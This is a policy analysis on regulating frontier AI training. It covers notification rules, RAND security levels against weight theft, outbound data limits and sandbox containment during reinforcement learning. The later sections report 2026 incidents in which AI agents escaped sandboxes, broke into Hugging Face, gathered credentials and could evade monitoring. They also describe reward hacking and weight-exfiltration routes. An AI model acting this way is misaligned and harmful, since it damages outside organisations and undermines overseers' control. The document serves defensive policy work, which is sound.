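| Contact for incidents | A duty officer whom officials can reach at any hour and who has the authority to stop the run; the provider's equivalent |

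SL3 is the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which are graded by the strength of the attacker they should resist. The notice gives only the level and the fact that someone checked it. The assessor's report, which would list weaknesses, stays with the developer for inspectors to read on site.

The notification also deliberately omits the numbers of parameters and training tokens. A rival who saw the compute figure could work out only the product of the two, and so could not tell the planned model from one with twice the parameters and half the training data.

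The notice's section on planned tests should list the dangers the developer will look for. BIS's list is a reasonable start. It covered help for non-experts seeking biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A drafter could also add a line on how far the developer uses AI to build the model, the subject of the disclosure framework DiMolfetta reported on. Knowing whether AI agents can change the training code would help an authority judge how far it can rely on the rest of the form.

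The incident contact may be the most useful item in the notification. If an intelligence agency learns at two in the morning that someone is copying the weights, a forecast of test scores will not help much, and the agency will need the phone number of a person who can act.

### When each notice would fall due

The two real schemes give quite different dates for the same run. The table assumes that the developer intends to sell the model in the EU and decides on 11 June to train on 60 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. This change raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and moves the finish to about 15 August.

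| Date in 2027 | Event | BIS proposal | EU Article 52 | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Developer settles the plan and signs for the chips | – | Two weeks begin | Two weeks begin |
| 15 February | – | – | Notice due | Notice due |
| 15 April | – | Notice due, covering plans up to 15 October | – | – |
| 3 May | Run starts | – | – | – |
| 15 May | – | Answers due, if BIS sent its questions on 15 April | – | – |
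| 11 June | Developer extends the run | – | No update required | One week begins |
| 18 June | – | – | – | Update due |
| 15 July | – | Next quarterly notice, the first to mention the extension | – | – |

Under the BIS proposal, the agency would have learned of the run 18 days before it started. The company could have waited until at least day 13 of training to answer the security questions, and an incomplete answer could have added another two weeks. The six-month look-ahead gives advance notice of a run only if the company already has a plan for it on one of the four reporting dates. A developer that made its plan on 16 April, with chips already available, could train for 69 days and finish before it next had to report.

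The EU deadline falls 77 days before the start, but only because this developer committed early. The suggested rule keeps that deadline, two weeks after the developer commits to the run, and adds a minimum of 30 days before the start. Notice is due on whichever date comes first. The minimum would cover the developer that decides in April. It also creates a short waiting period, so the law should state that the developer may begin on the planned date without waiting for a reply, unless a court or another law prevents it. Otherwise officials could turn the notice requirement into an approval requirement by failing to acknowledge the notice.

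Updates need a list of triggers, since developers adjust training runs constantly and nobody wants a form for every adjustment. Four changes seem worth reporting within a week:

- Planned compute rises by more than 30%, or crosses a legal threshold.
- The run or a full copy of the weights moves to another site or another owner.
- Security falls below the level in the notice.
- A test result is well above the forecast range.

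The extension on 11 June adds 50%, so it qualifies. The 30% figure matches the margin of error that the Commission allows in a compute estimate, so an honest developer does not have to report a change that is only estimation error. A week is too long to wait for an update about a fall in security, and a drafter might reasonably require that update within a day.

### Who receives the notice and what they may do with it

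Both schemes send notices to a single body. BIS is an export-control agency with long experience of confidential industrial surveys, and the Commission's AI Office is a specialist regulator that supervises the largest models. Either kind of body can work. One office should hold the notices, because sending copies to every interested department would create more chances of a leak. The statute should include a short list of who else may read them and for what purpose. The cloud provider's reports should go to the same office so that it can compare them with the notices.

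Even without power over the run itself, the recipient can use the 77 days to check the compute estimate, ask follow-up questions, arrange for government testers to be available on 6 June and warn the developer about a group that has been attacking similar companies. The Defense Production Act also allows officials to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but BIS proposed to use only the power to ask questions. A new law should include inspection, at least for the security item, because a developer's description of its own defences is weak evidence that they work.

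### Objections to notice

**Some early compute estimates will be wrong**, because chips break down and developers abandon runs that go badly. If the total turns out lower than planned, the only consequence is an unnecessary form, and the update rule covers totals that turn out higher. The developer has also already relied on the same estimate in committing about US$167 million of its own money.

Forecasts of capabilities deserve much less trust. BIS already sensibly tells companies in its ordinary surveys that it understands forecasts to be speculative. A notification law should likewise not penalize honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong, and should reserve penalties for developers that hide a result or fail to correct the notice. If it penalized inaccurate forecasts, developers would give ranges too wide to be useful.

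**Notices reveal trade secrets and attract spies.** This is the most serious objection. A stolen copy of the specimen would give a thief the site, the dates, the strength of the defences and the name of someone to impersonate. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but this does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into their computers. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should store it. In the same document, BIS told companies to send their first notification by email.

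The best protection is to leave sensitive details out of the notice. Outsiders can already find a large data centre from its size and power supply, so a competent spy would learn little from the short form beyond the dates and the security level. A full questionnaire on cybersecurity would be riskier, because it would collect the weaknesses of every leading developer in one place. The objection that notices could help spies is a good reason to inspect security on site and to delete notices a year or two after the run, but not to abandon notification altogether.

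Agencies would need few staff to read companies' reports, because the volume is small. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that companies would spend 5,000 hours writing them. If officials spent as long reading them, that would keep about three people busy. BIS assumes that its general survey programme takes 28,000 respondents 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in total, so AI reporting would have added less than 2%.

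Finding people with the right skills is harder than finding enough people, though. Those three people would have to notice that a forecast was implausible or that a utilisation figure was too low, and anyone who can do that can earn far more at the companies filing the notices. An agency that cannot hire them might borrow engineers from a national laboratory. If it has no one with these skills, it should ask for a shorter form, since the contact details and dates are useful even to a reader who knows nothing about machine learning.

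Advance notice can be useful even without a power to act on it, because governments have other powers and use them with or without good information. Critics who say such notice achieves little have a point about the EU form, from which an official could learn little more than that a large model was coming. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, even to the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic took two models offline, and Commerce fully reversed its position weeks later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). Earlier notice might not have changed that decision, but it would have given officials several months to think before they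 used an export rule on a finished product.

### Notice or prior approval

The best argument for prior approval is that a training run becomes more expensive to stop every week, and the developer's managers and investors will resist stopping it more strongly. On 1 February the example developer has a plan and a contract. By 6 June it has spent about US$83 million, half the cost of the run, and has a half-trained model that a thief would want. An authority that can only receive notices has to find another legal power, gather evidence and persuade a judge while the training continues. Under prior approval, the developer has to persuade the authority before training starts. It is reasonable to put that burden on the developer if a single run could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

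Requiring approval also protects cautious companies. A developer that wants to delay to improve its security may fear that a competitor won't wait. If both need approval on the same terms, neither gains by neglecting security.

The case for requiring notice rather than approval starts with how little evidence exists before training. Officials would have no model to test, only a compute figure, some results from smaller models and a forecast. If they had to approve or refuse training on that basis, they would probably either approve everything, which would make the procedure a slow form of notice, or refuse according to instinct and political pressure. The Anthropic episode is some evidence of the second danger, but it is limited evidence because Commerce was stretching an export power to cover AI models, whereas a proper approval law would set public criteria and deadlines.

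Delay is also expensive. At US$2 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips cost US$2.4 million a day. A 30-day delay in the decision would cost US$72 million, more than two-fifths of the price of the run. Developers could avoid most of this cost by applying before the rental began, but only if the authority kept to its timetable. The largest companies could put idle chips to other uses, while a smaller company with a single project might run out of money.

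Staged approval partly answers the objection about evidence. The developer could start training after giving notice but would need consent to continue past 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By then officials would have test results from the actual model. This is the most defensible form of approval for dangerous capabilities, and it would suit a government that already had skilled testers. However, it would come too late to prevent theft in the first 35 days. If the cluster had to stop for the review, each day would again cost US$2.4 million.

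Notice is the better choice for a first law, combined with a security condition that the developer must meet before training starts. At that stage an inspector can check locks, access records and network connections, but not what the model will later be able to do. The authority also needs a way to stop a run in three cases: the developer gave no notice or false notice, the required security is missing, or tests show a specific and serious danger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a possible procedure, in which the Commerce Department must ask a federal judge to halt a model. The draft bill covers release and use, so a legislature would have to extend it to training and give the judge a deadline of days. If the developer gave notice on 15 February, inspectors could visit the example site in March and the authority could be in court in April, before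 training began.

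## Protecting model weights from theft during training

A duty to secure a training run is vague unless the law states which attackers the developer must keep out. Good passwords and a locked door may stop an amateur, but not a foreign intelligence service. Most proposals describe this difference using the RAND scale, on which the example developer reported security level 3 (SL3).

### RAND's five levels

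*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report that introduced the scale, drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from national security agencies, the security industry and independent AI research. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins, and looked for real cases of each. They also sorted attackers into five classes and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method against a technology company with ordinary defences. The experts put the chance of success through bribery at 60–80% for the most capable criminal groups and other non-state attackers, and at over 80% for the strongest states.

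Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should resist | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security review |
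| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Machines reserved for the weights; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; armed guards; tightly restricted suppliers |

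RAND also counts independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 has two, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A drafter should therefore treat the upper levels as informed judgement rather than tested engineering. SL3 also doesn't cover attacks by state intelligence agencies, so the example developer could fully comply with an SL3 rule and still lose its weights if one attacked the Ohio cluster.

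### Work since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since begun to work out what SL5 would require, and in March 2026 it published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to US$1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It acknowledges contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but does not claim that everyone listed endorses it.

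In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) made the bolder claim that companies could build SL5 facilities now with proven technology. But these facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software and few connections. Developers change their code throughout training, so the claim does not apply to training clusters.

Official standards are less advanced. In July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) drafted *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for NIST, the US standards agency. The draft identifies gaps in AI data-centre security. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and proposes basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) listed talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on a framework for a federal standard.

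The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others had made no public security commitment. Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues that some of its old commitments, including one based on a RAND security level, make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry. The "ASL-3 protections" Anthropic refers to are based on the company's own scale, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3.

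Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The layers of a protected environment

An attacker needs only one way in, so a developer cannot make up for an unguarded loading bay with better passwords. In a rented data centre, the developer and the cloud provider each control some of the ways in, and either can assume that the other is watching. In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew on 21 experts and named weaknesses that fall between several vendors as one of the most urgent areas for improvement. A law should therefore assign each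 task to the company that controls the equipment or people concerned. For the example run, the division could look like this:

| Layer | Developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Building and staff | Vets its own staff and lists who may enter | Guards and searches the site; vets and escorts technicians |
| Hardware | Specifies security features before signing; tests a sample of chips | Reserves the machines; removes unneeded ports; inspects for tampering |
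| Network | Decides what data must leave | Installs the outbound limit and keeps control of it |
| Access to weights | Approves people, code and copies | Has no account that can read the weights |
| Encryption | Holds the keys | Supplies chips that can prove what software they are running |
| Suppliers | Checks software and training data | Checks chips, cables, power and cooling equipment |
| Logging | Records every use of the weights | Records entry to the building, maintenance and network traffic |
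| Outside testing | Commissions the test and fixes its own faults | Admits the testers and fixes faults in the site |

At SL3, the building needs at least two locked or staffed barriers on every route to the machines. RAND also suggests searching for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs its own room, and nobody may bring a phone near it. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose a building much like the rooms governments use for secret intelligence, with no windows and with shielding against radio signals. The shielding matters because computers give off electromagnetic signals and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and a spy with the right equipment can sometimes infer an encryption key from either.

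Staff are harder to secure than physical barriers. At SL3, RAND recommends screening people with access to the weights every six months. Thiergart and colleagues propose adding five grades of vetting and letting nobody into the most sensitive areas alone. These rules need to cover the cloud provider's technicians too, since a technician replacing a failed drive is physically closer to the weights than most of the developer's researchers.

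**The hardware** should be used only for the protected work. At SL3, machines that hold weights cannot also serve other customers, and RAND recommends a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. At SL4, the provider also removes cameras, wireless parts and unneeded ports. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, though a more specialised service might. The example developer could rent an SL3 cluster if the provider reserved the machines and the network for it. For SL4, it would probably need a custom contract and perhaps a different building.

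Security interferes with research most when it restricts access to the weights. Engineers are used to opening a model and looking at any part of it. At SL3, they would instead use software that returns results without revealing the weights. Even an apparently harmless function can defeat this protection. If a program lets a user read one weight at a time, the user can copy the whole example model by running the program 500 billion times. RAND would limit flexible, output-capped access to 100 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and the ability to make copies to 20. Some of the experts thought even these numbers were far too high, while others saw no need for such cuts.

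Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a sealed part of the processor, which runs approved code and lets outsiders verify what is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have set out the guarantees a service provider would need to offer, including isolated memory and cryptographic proof of the software in use. This approach is especially useful for rented clusters because the developer would no longer have to trust everyone with access to the machines.

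The available chips do not yet fully provide this. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips, including the H100s in the example, did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues found the same gap in commercial products in 2026, and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of their protection. An attacker can also get the weights out by chaining together approved programs whose operations are harmless on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treats protecting weights from the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

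Suppliers can compromise a cluster before the developer switches it on. IAPS worries about tampering with cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips. Training data is another route of attack, because someone can plant text that gives a model a hidden behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area until the developer has screened it. They concede that no current screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so a law can require the separate area but not reliable screening.

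Security logs help only if a thief cannot edit them. At SL4, RAND recommends sending them to a separate network through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to travelling in one direction. In a rented data centre, the developer and the cloud provider could also each keep a copy of the other's logs, so that one corrupt administrator could not erase both copies.

**Outside testers** should try to break into the system with the developer's help. At SL3, RAND recommends giving them the design, the code and an employee's login, because a real attacker may get these too. At SL4, the developer would also plant software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself out. The example developer's assessor should have seen the testers' results before confirming SL3 in January.

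### What an outbound data limit buys

Weights are unusual secrets because they are so large. At two bytes each, the example model's 500 billion parameters take up 1 terabyte. A thief would need only 250 gigabytes, since models still work reasonably well with only four bits per parameter, according to RAND.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
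| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 5% of the weights' size a year, RAND's example for SL4 (about 13 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 5 years |

At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy the full weights in a few hours. A limit of 10 megabits a second gives the security team days to notice, but a thief who went unnoticed could take seven full copies over the 69-day run. Under the SL4 limit, a thief who went unnoticed for the whole run would get about 9.5 gigabytes, less than 1% of the full weights.

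The limit has to be physical, such as a cable or device that cannot carry more data. If the developer's engineers could raise it with a software setting, a corrupt engineer could do the same. That risk is a good reason to give the cloud provider control of the limit, because a thief would then need help inside two companies.

A low limit on outgoing data is easier to impose on a training cluster than on most systems. The example run takes in 40 trillion tokens of data, or about 160 terabytes at four bytes a token, but it mainly needs to send out progress reports, test results and error messages. A popular chatbot is much harder to restrict. If it produced a million tokens a second, its ordinary answers would add up to a terabyte every three days, and a thief could hide weights among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this problem by checking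 the model's outputs, aiming to slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

Even so, RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Much depends on how low the limit is set. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole. For the example model, 5% of that smaller size would be 5 gigabytes a year, or about 160 bytes a second. That is two lines of text each second, enough for a progress report but not for finding out why a run has failed, which engineers would have to do inside the protected area.

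Rules should limit the data that can leave the network each month to a share of the model's size rather than a fixed amount. RAND's example for an isolated SL5 network allows 50 gigabytes a month and requires several people to review each transfer. If that review failed, a thief could still remove a compressed copy of the example model in five months.

Data limits do not stop someone from physically removing a drive, sabotaging the work, or training a competing model on answers that the developer sells. They also do little to protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a person can pass on some valuable training methods in a short conversation. The developer must also eventually move the finished weights to the machines that will serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues would send them on encrypted physical media, which avoids the network risk and requires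 a smaller number of trips, which guards can watch.

### Three ways to write the rule

A law can list the required controls, name the attacker that the developer must withstand, or require a certificate from an approved assessor.

Compliance is easiest to inspect when the rule is a list of security measures. An official can check whether a door has two locks or how many people can copy the weights. Guo and Tomlinson's draft could become such a list, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their list as additions to NIST's catalogue of controls, which many high-security organisations already use. But lists go out of date, and a company can satisfy every item and still leave an old copy of the weights on a forgotten server. RAND warned that its own measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

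The EU mostly sets an outcome. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This standard can adapt to new threats but gives engineers little guidance. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is somewhat more specific. Developers who sign it set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. That minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The Code also lists protective measures, though signatories can substitute others that achieve the same purpose.

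Naming the attacker that developers must defend against makes the rule's purpose clearer, but it also makes the rule difficult to enforce. After a theft, the developer can argue that the thief must have been a state. A judge is also unlikely to be able to determine before a theft whether a developer's security would stop a given attacker, since RAND's experts could not agree on whether SL3 measures would stop a state.

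Certification leaves the technical judgement to someone who has visited the site. The US government tried a version of this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted where companies could export advanced chips. Data-centre operators could apply for universal or national authorisation, each with conditions on access and security, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the rule's policy of weighing the "security requirements agreed to by the recipient".

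An operator that wanted chips therefore had a commercial reason to protect its site. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the export rule, so there is no evidence of how well its security conditions would have worked. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Even in force, the export rule would not have covered chips that stayed in the United States.

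The three methods work best together. The statute should specify the kind of attacker that security must withstand, because that is a political choice about how much risk to accept. An agency should publish controls that normally satisfy the requirement and accept equivalents. An assessor should then certify the site and the developer's practices before training starts, and check again after any major change. The provider could reuse the site certificate for its next customer, but each developer would need its own certificate covering staff, code and access to the weights.

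For a run like the example, some way behind the frontier, SL3 is a reasonable minimum today, and the developer can meet it on rented hardware. The most capable models should be held to SL4, with a deadline that gives providers time to build for it. Article 55 does not specify when protection must begin, so a drafter should require it before the first weights exist. The duty can end if the developer publishes the weights, since guarding one copy is then pointless. A plan to publish should not be enough, because the developer may decide to keep the model private after seeing test results during training.

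### Cost, building time and research speed

RAND did not estimate what its security levels would cost, but its suggested staffing gives a rough idea. It recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, for SL3, and about 100 people for SL4. Assuming each person costs US$400,000 a year, the minimum teams would cost about US$10 million a year at SL3 and US$40 million at SL4. Guards, special hardware and building work would cost extra.

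Building protection into a data centre costs less than adding it later, and IAPS notes that some features have to be there from the start. This is a strong reason to publish the standard early, even if the duty takes effect years later, because companies are already building the data centres that will train the next few generations of models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

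The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the ability, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), a co-leader of the group gave the goal as three years, ideally less. The timeline for much of this work depends on chips, because manufacturers need years to add a security feature and a developer has little influence over a finished design.

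Evidence on how much security slows research comes from expert opinion, not measurements. RAND's interviewees argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Many existing tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings need full access to the weights, so using them outside an isolated network would not meet even SL3. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming in the areas that hold the weights and allow only tested and signed code there. They would let researchers experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network.

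At SL4, RAND would make engineers wait at least 24 hours before adopting a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that colleagues have time to spot a malicious one. If a fault in that code stopped the example cluster during a run, the wait to adopt a fix would alone cost US$2.4 million. A developer could reduce this risk by testing the code thoroughly before the run, which a security team would want anyway.

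SL5 could also prevent developers from spreading a training run over several sites. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, protected areas in different buildings could not connect to each other by network, and large transfers would have to travel on physical media. They tentatively suggest exchanging updates once a day by courier, which might suit some reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether this would work. The restriction would not affect the example run, which uses a single site.

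### State help and the advantage of large firms

RAND thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place. This is convincing for staff vetting, because a company can check references and interview a candidate's former colleagues but cannot consult intelligence files to find out whether the candidate works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues regard private vetting as a possible weak point and suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Governments and their contractors can also get stronger encryption equipment than other companies can, and can use a programme of trusted chip factories.

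The feasibility of SL5 does not depend on the state alone. Much of the missing technology has to come from chip companies, and RAND did not consider government accreditation of the site necessary. State involvement also does not guarantee safety, since IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. A legislature should not require SL5 of private developers until it has offered them vetting and threat intelligence, which it can do without taking over the training run.

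Strict rules would burden small developers more than large ones. The US$40 million security team would take nearly a quarter of the example developer's US$167 million training budget, but only 2.4% of the budget of a company that spent ten times as much on training. Large companies are also more likely to own their data centres, so they can design the protection themselves, while small developers must find a provider willing to offer it.

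IAPS argues that if security is left to the market, companies will underinvest in it because they do not bear all the harm of a breach, some of which falls on national security and on other firms. Anthropic's change of policy is an example of the pressure on cautious companies, which a common rule would relieve.

Shared facilities would ease the burden on small developers. A provider could build one SL4 hall and rent it to several developers in turn, spreading the cost of the walls, guards and network equipment among them. It would have to wipe and inspect the machines between customers, and each developer would still need its own security team. If only two or three providers offered such halls, small developers would depend heavily on them, and some would probably be priced out of the largest runs. Governments could reduce that effect by paying for research that every developer needs. IAPS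 proposes public funding for work on hardening AI chips, securing hardware supply chains and preventing the theft of weights.

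## Keeping the model under training inside its environment

A cluster that meets SL3 or SL4 is hard for a thief to enter, but the model under training is already inside it. This matters little during pre-training, when the model only predicts text. During reinforcement learning, however, the model may use software tools by writing commands that computers carry out. Developers normally run those commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits which files, programs and networks they can reach.

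Reinforcement learning can also strengthen the wrong behaviour. A model that copies an answer from a website may score as well as one that solves the problem, and training then rewards the copying. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that has learned to copy answers may therefore look for ways onto the internet without being told to.

Limits on outbound data do little to stop a model from sending harmful commands out of its environment, because a command may be a single line of text, which would pass even a limit of 160 bytes a second. A containment rule therefore has to control where data can go as well as how much leaves.

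Containment has to be ready by 6 June 2027, when the example developer first tests the half-trained model, because those tests may include hacking tasks, and the worst incident so far happened during tests of that kind. The developer finishes pre-training on about 11 July. Reinforcement learning will take another 14 days if it adds 20% to the compute and the cluster works at the same speed.

### The incidents of 2026

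In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to its messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI attributes the incident to models with reduced safeguards that used unauthorised means to pursue very hard tasks, in an environment with unknown software flaws.

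The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff made the connection the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. It then quarantined the weights of the main model involved and suspended many research jobs that could run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also made these pauses because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

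On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a configuration error that left another organisation's test environment open to the internet, and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where the model was supposed to have internet access. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Some of those tasks were still paused on 31 August.

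The next incident happened during a training run on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert and a staff member acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. A pause that long would cost the example developer about US$26 million in idle chips.

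The July breach also bears on when duties should begin. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered it. Agents first gained unintended internet access during training, on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and one of OpenAI's teams saw instances of this at about that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

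### Requirements an inspector can check

The two companies' accounts and their later changes support a fairly short list of requirements. Some directly address a failure in 2026, while others are ordinary good practice, and a drafter has to choose their details.

| Requirement | What an inspector can check | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network access by default | Try to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox, before the first test and after each change | Evidence: all the incidents involved internet access |
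| Approved exceptions | Compare the network's settings with a list giving each connection's destination, purpose, approver and end date | Judgement, though configuration errors contributed to two of the disclosures |
| Separate credentials | Search the environment for passwords and keys; confirm that accounts used there open nothing else | Evidence: the July agents collected credentials at two companies |
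| Independent logs | Compare an hour of the developer's records with the cloud provider's; confirm that neither company can edit the other's copy | Mostly judgement |
| A tested way to stop the run | Order a stop without warning and time it | Evidence: the September run did not stop as expected |
| Named people who can stop it | Phone the duty officer unannounced; read the document that gives them authority | Evidence: confusion among staff in September |
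| A deadline for reporting incidents | Compare the alert log with the reports the authority received | Evidence for having a deadline; judgement for its length |

The evidence is thin in places, because it comes from a few incidents at two companies, which mostly investigated themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the July incident independently. In a separate pilot review, they found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October. An inspector should therefore repeat at least some of a developer's tests instead of only reading the results.

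Exceptions need the most careful drafting. The list of exceptions should include any internal service that the model can use and that has its own outside connection, since isolating the sandbox achieves little if the model can reach the internet through that service. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models to allow no connection except the one to the model, keep the access keys outside the environment, and check the configuration before every evaluation. A training run has more connections than a test, but the same approach would work.

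**Stopping a run** requires noticing a problem, deciding to act, and cutting the model off. OpenAI built a system called Control Room for the last step. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. After staff or a monitoring system cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

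This is a sound design because it does not rely on the job responding to a stop command. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that other parts of the job may keep running, and that OpenAI has not published independent test results or the number of false alarms. An inspector's drill should therefore check that programs the model has already started also stop. In a rented data centre, the provider could hold a second switch that cuts the outside connection.

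Deciding to stop usually takes much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If everything works, the model is cut off a little over an hour after detection. No published evidence shows that 30 minutes is the right limit, but requiring staff to stop unless they can show the alert is false is worth copying. An hour's pause costs the example developer about US$100,000, so it can afford many false alarms.

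OpenAI has also proposed pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The run should instead pause automatically unless a named person records a decision to continue and the reason for it.

The reporting deadline should start when any employee or monitoring system first records unintended outside access. If it started when managers understood the incident, the May warnings would not have triggered it, because the people who led OpenAI's response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious the agents' activity was. With a 24-hour deadline, an authority would have received a short report by about the end of May. Officials might not have acted on it either, but they could have asked why the training was continuing. The developer should also have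 to warn any organisation whose systems its model has entered. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

Live monitoring makes these measures more useful. OpenAI did not run its main monitoring system on the July evaluations. It calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI had improved that version using lessons from the incident, so the result is a poor guide to how well the system would catch something new. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

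### Safety cases for training

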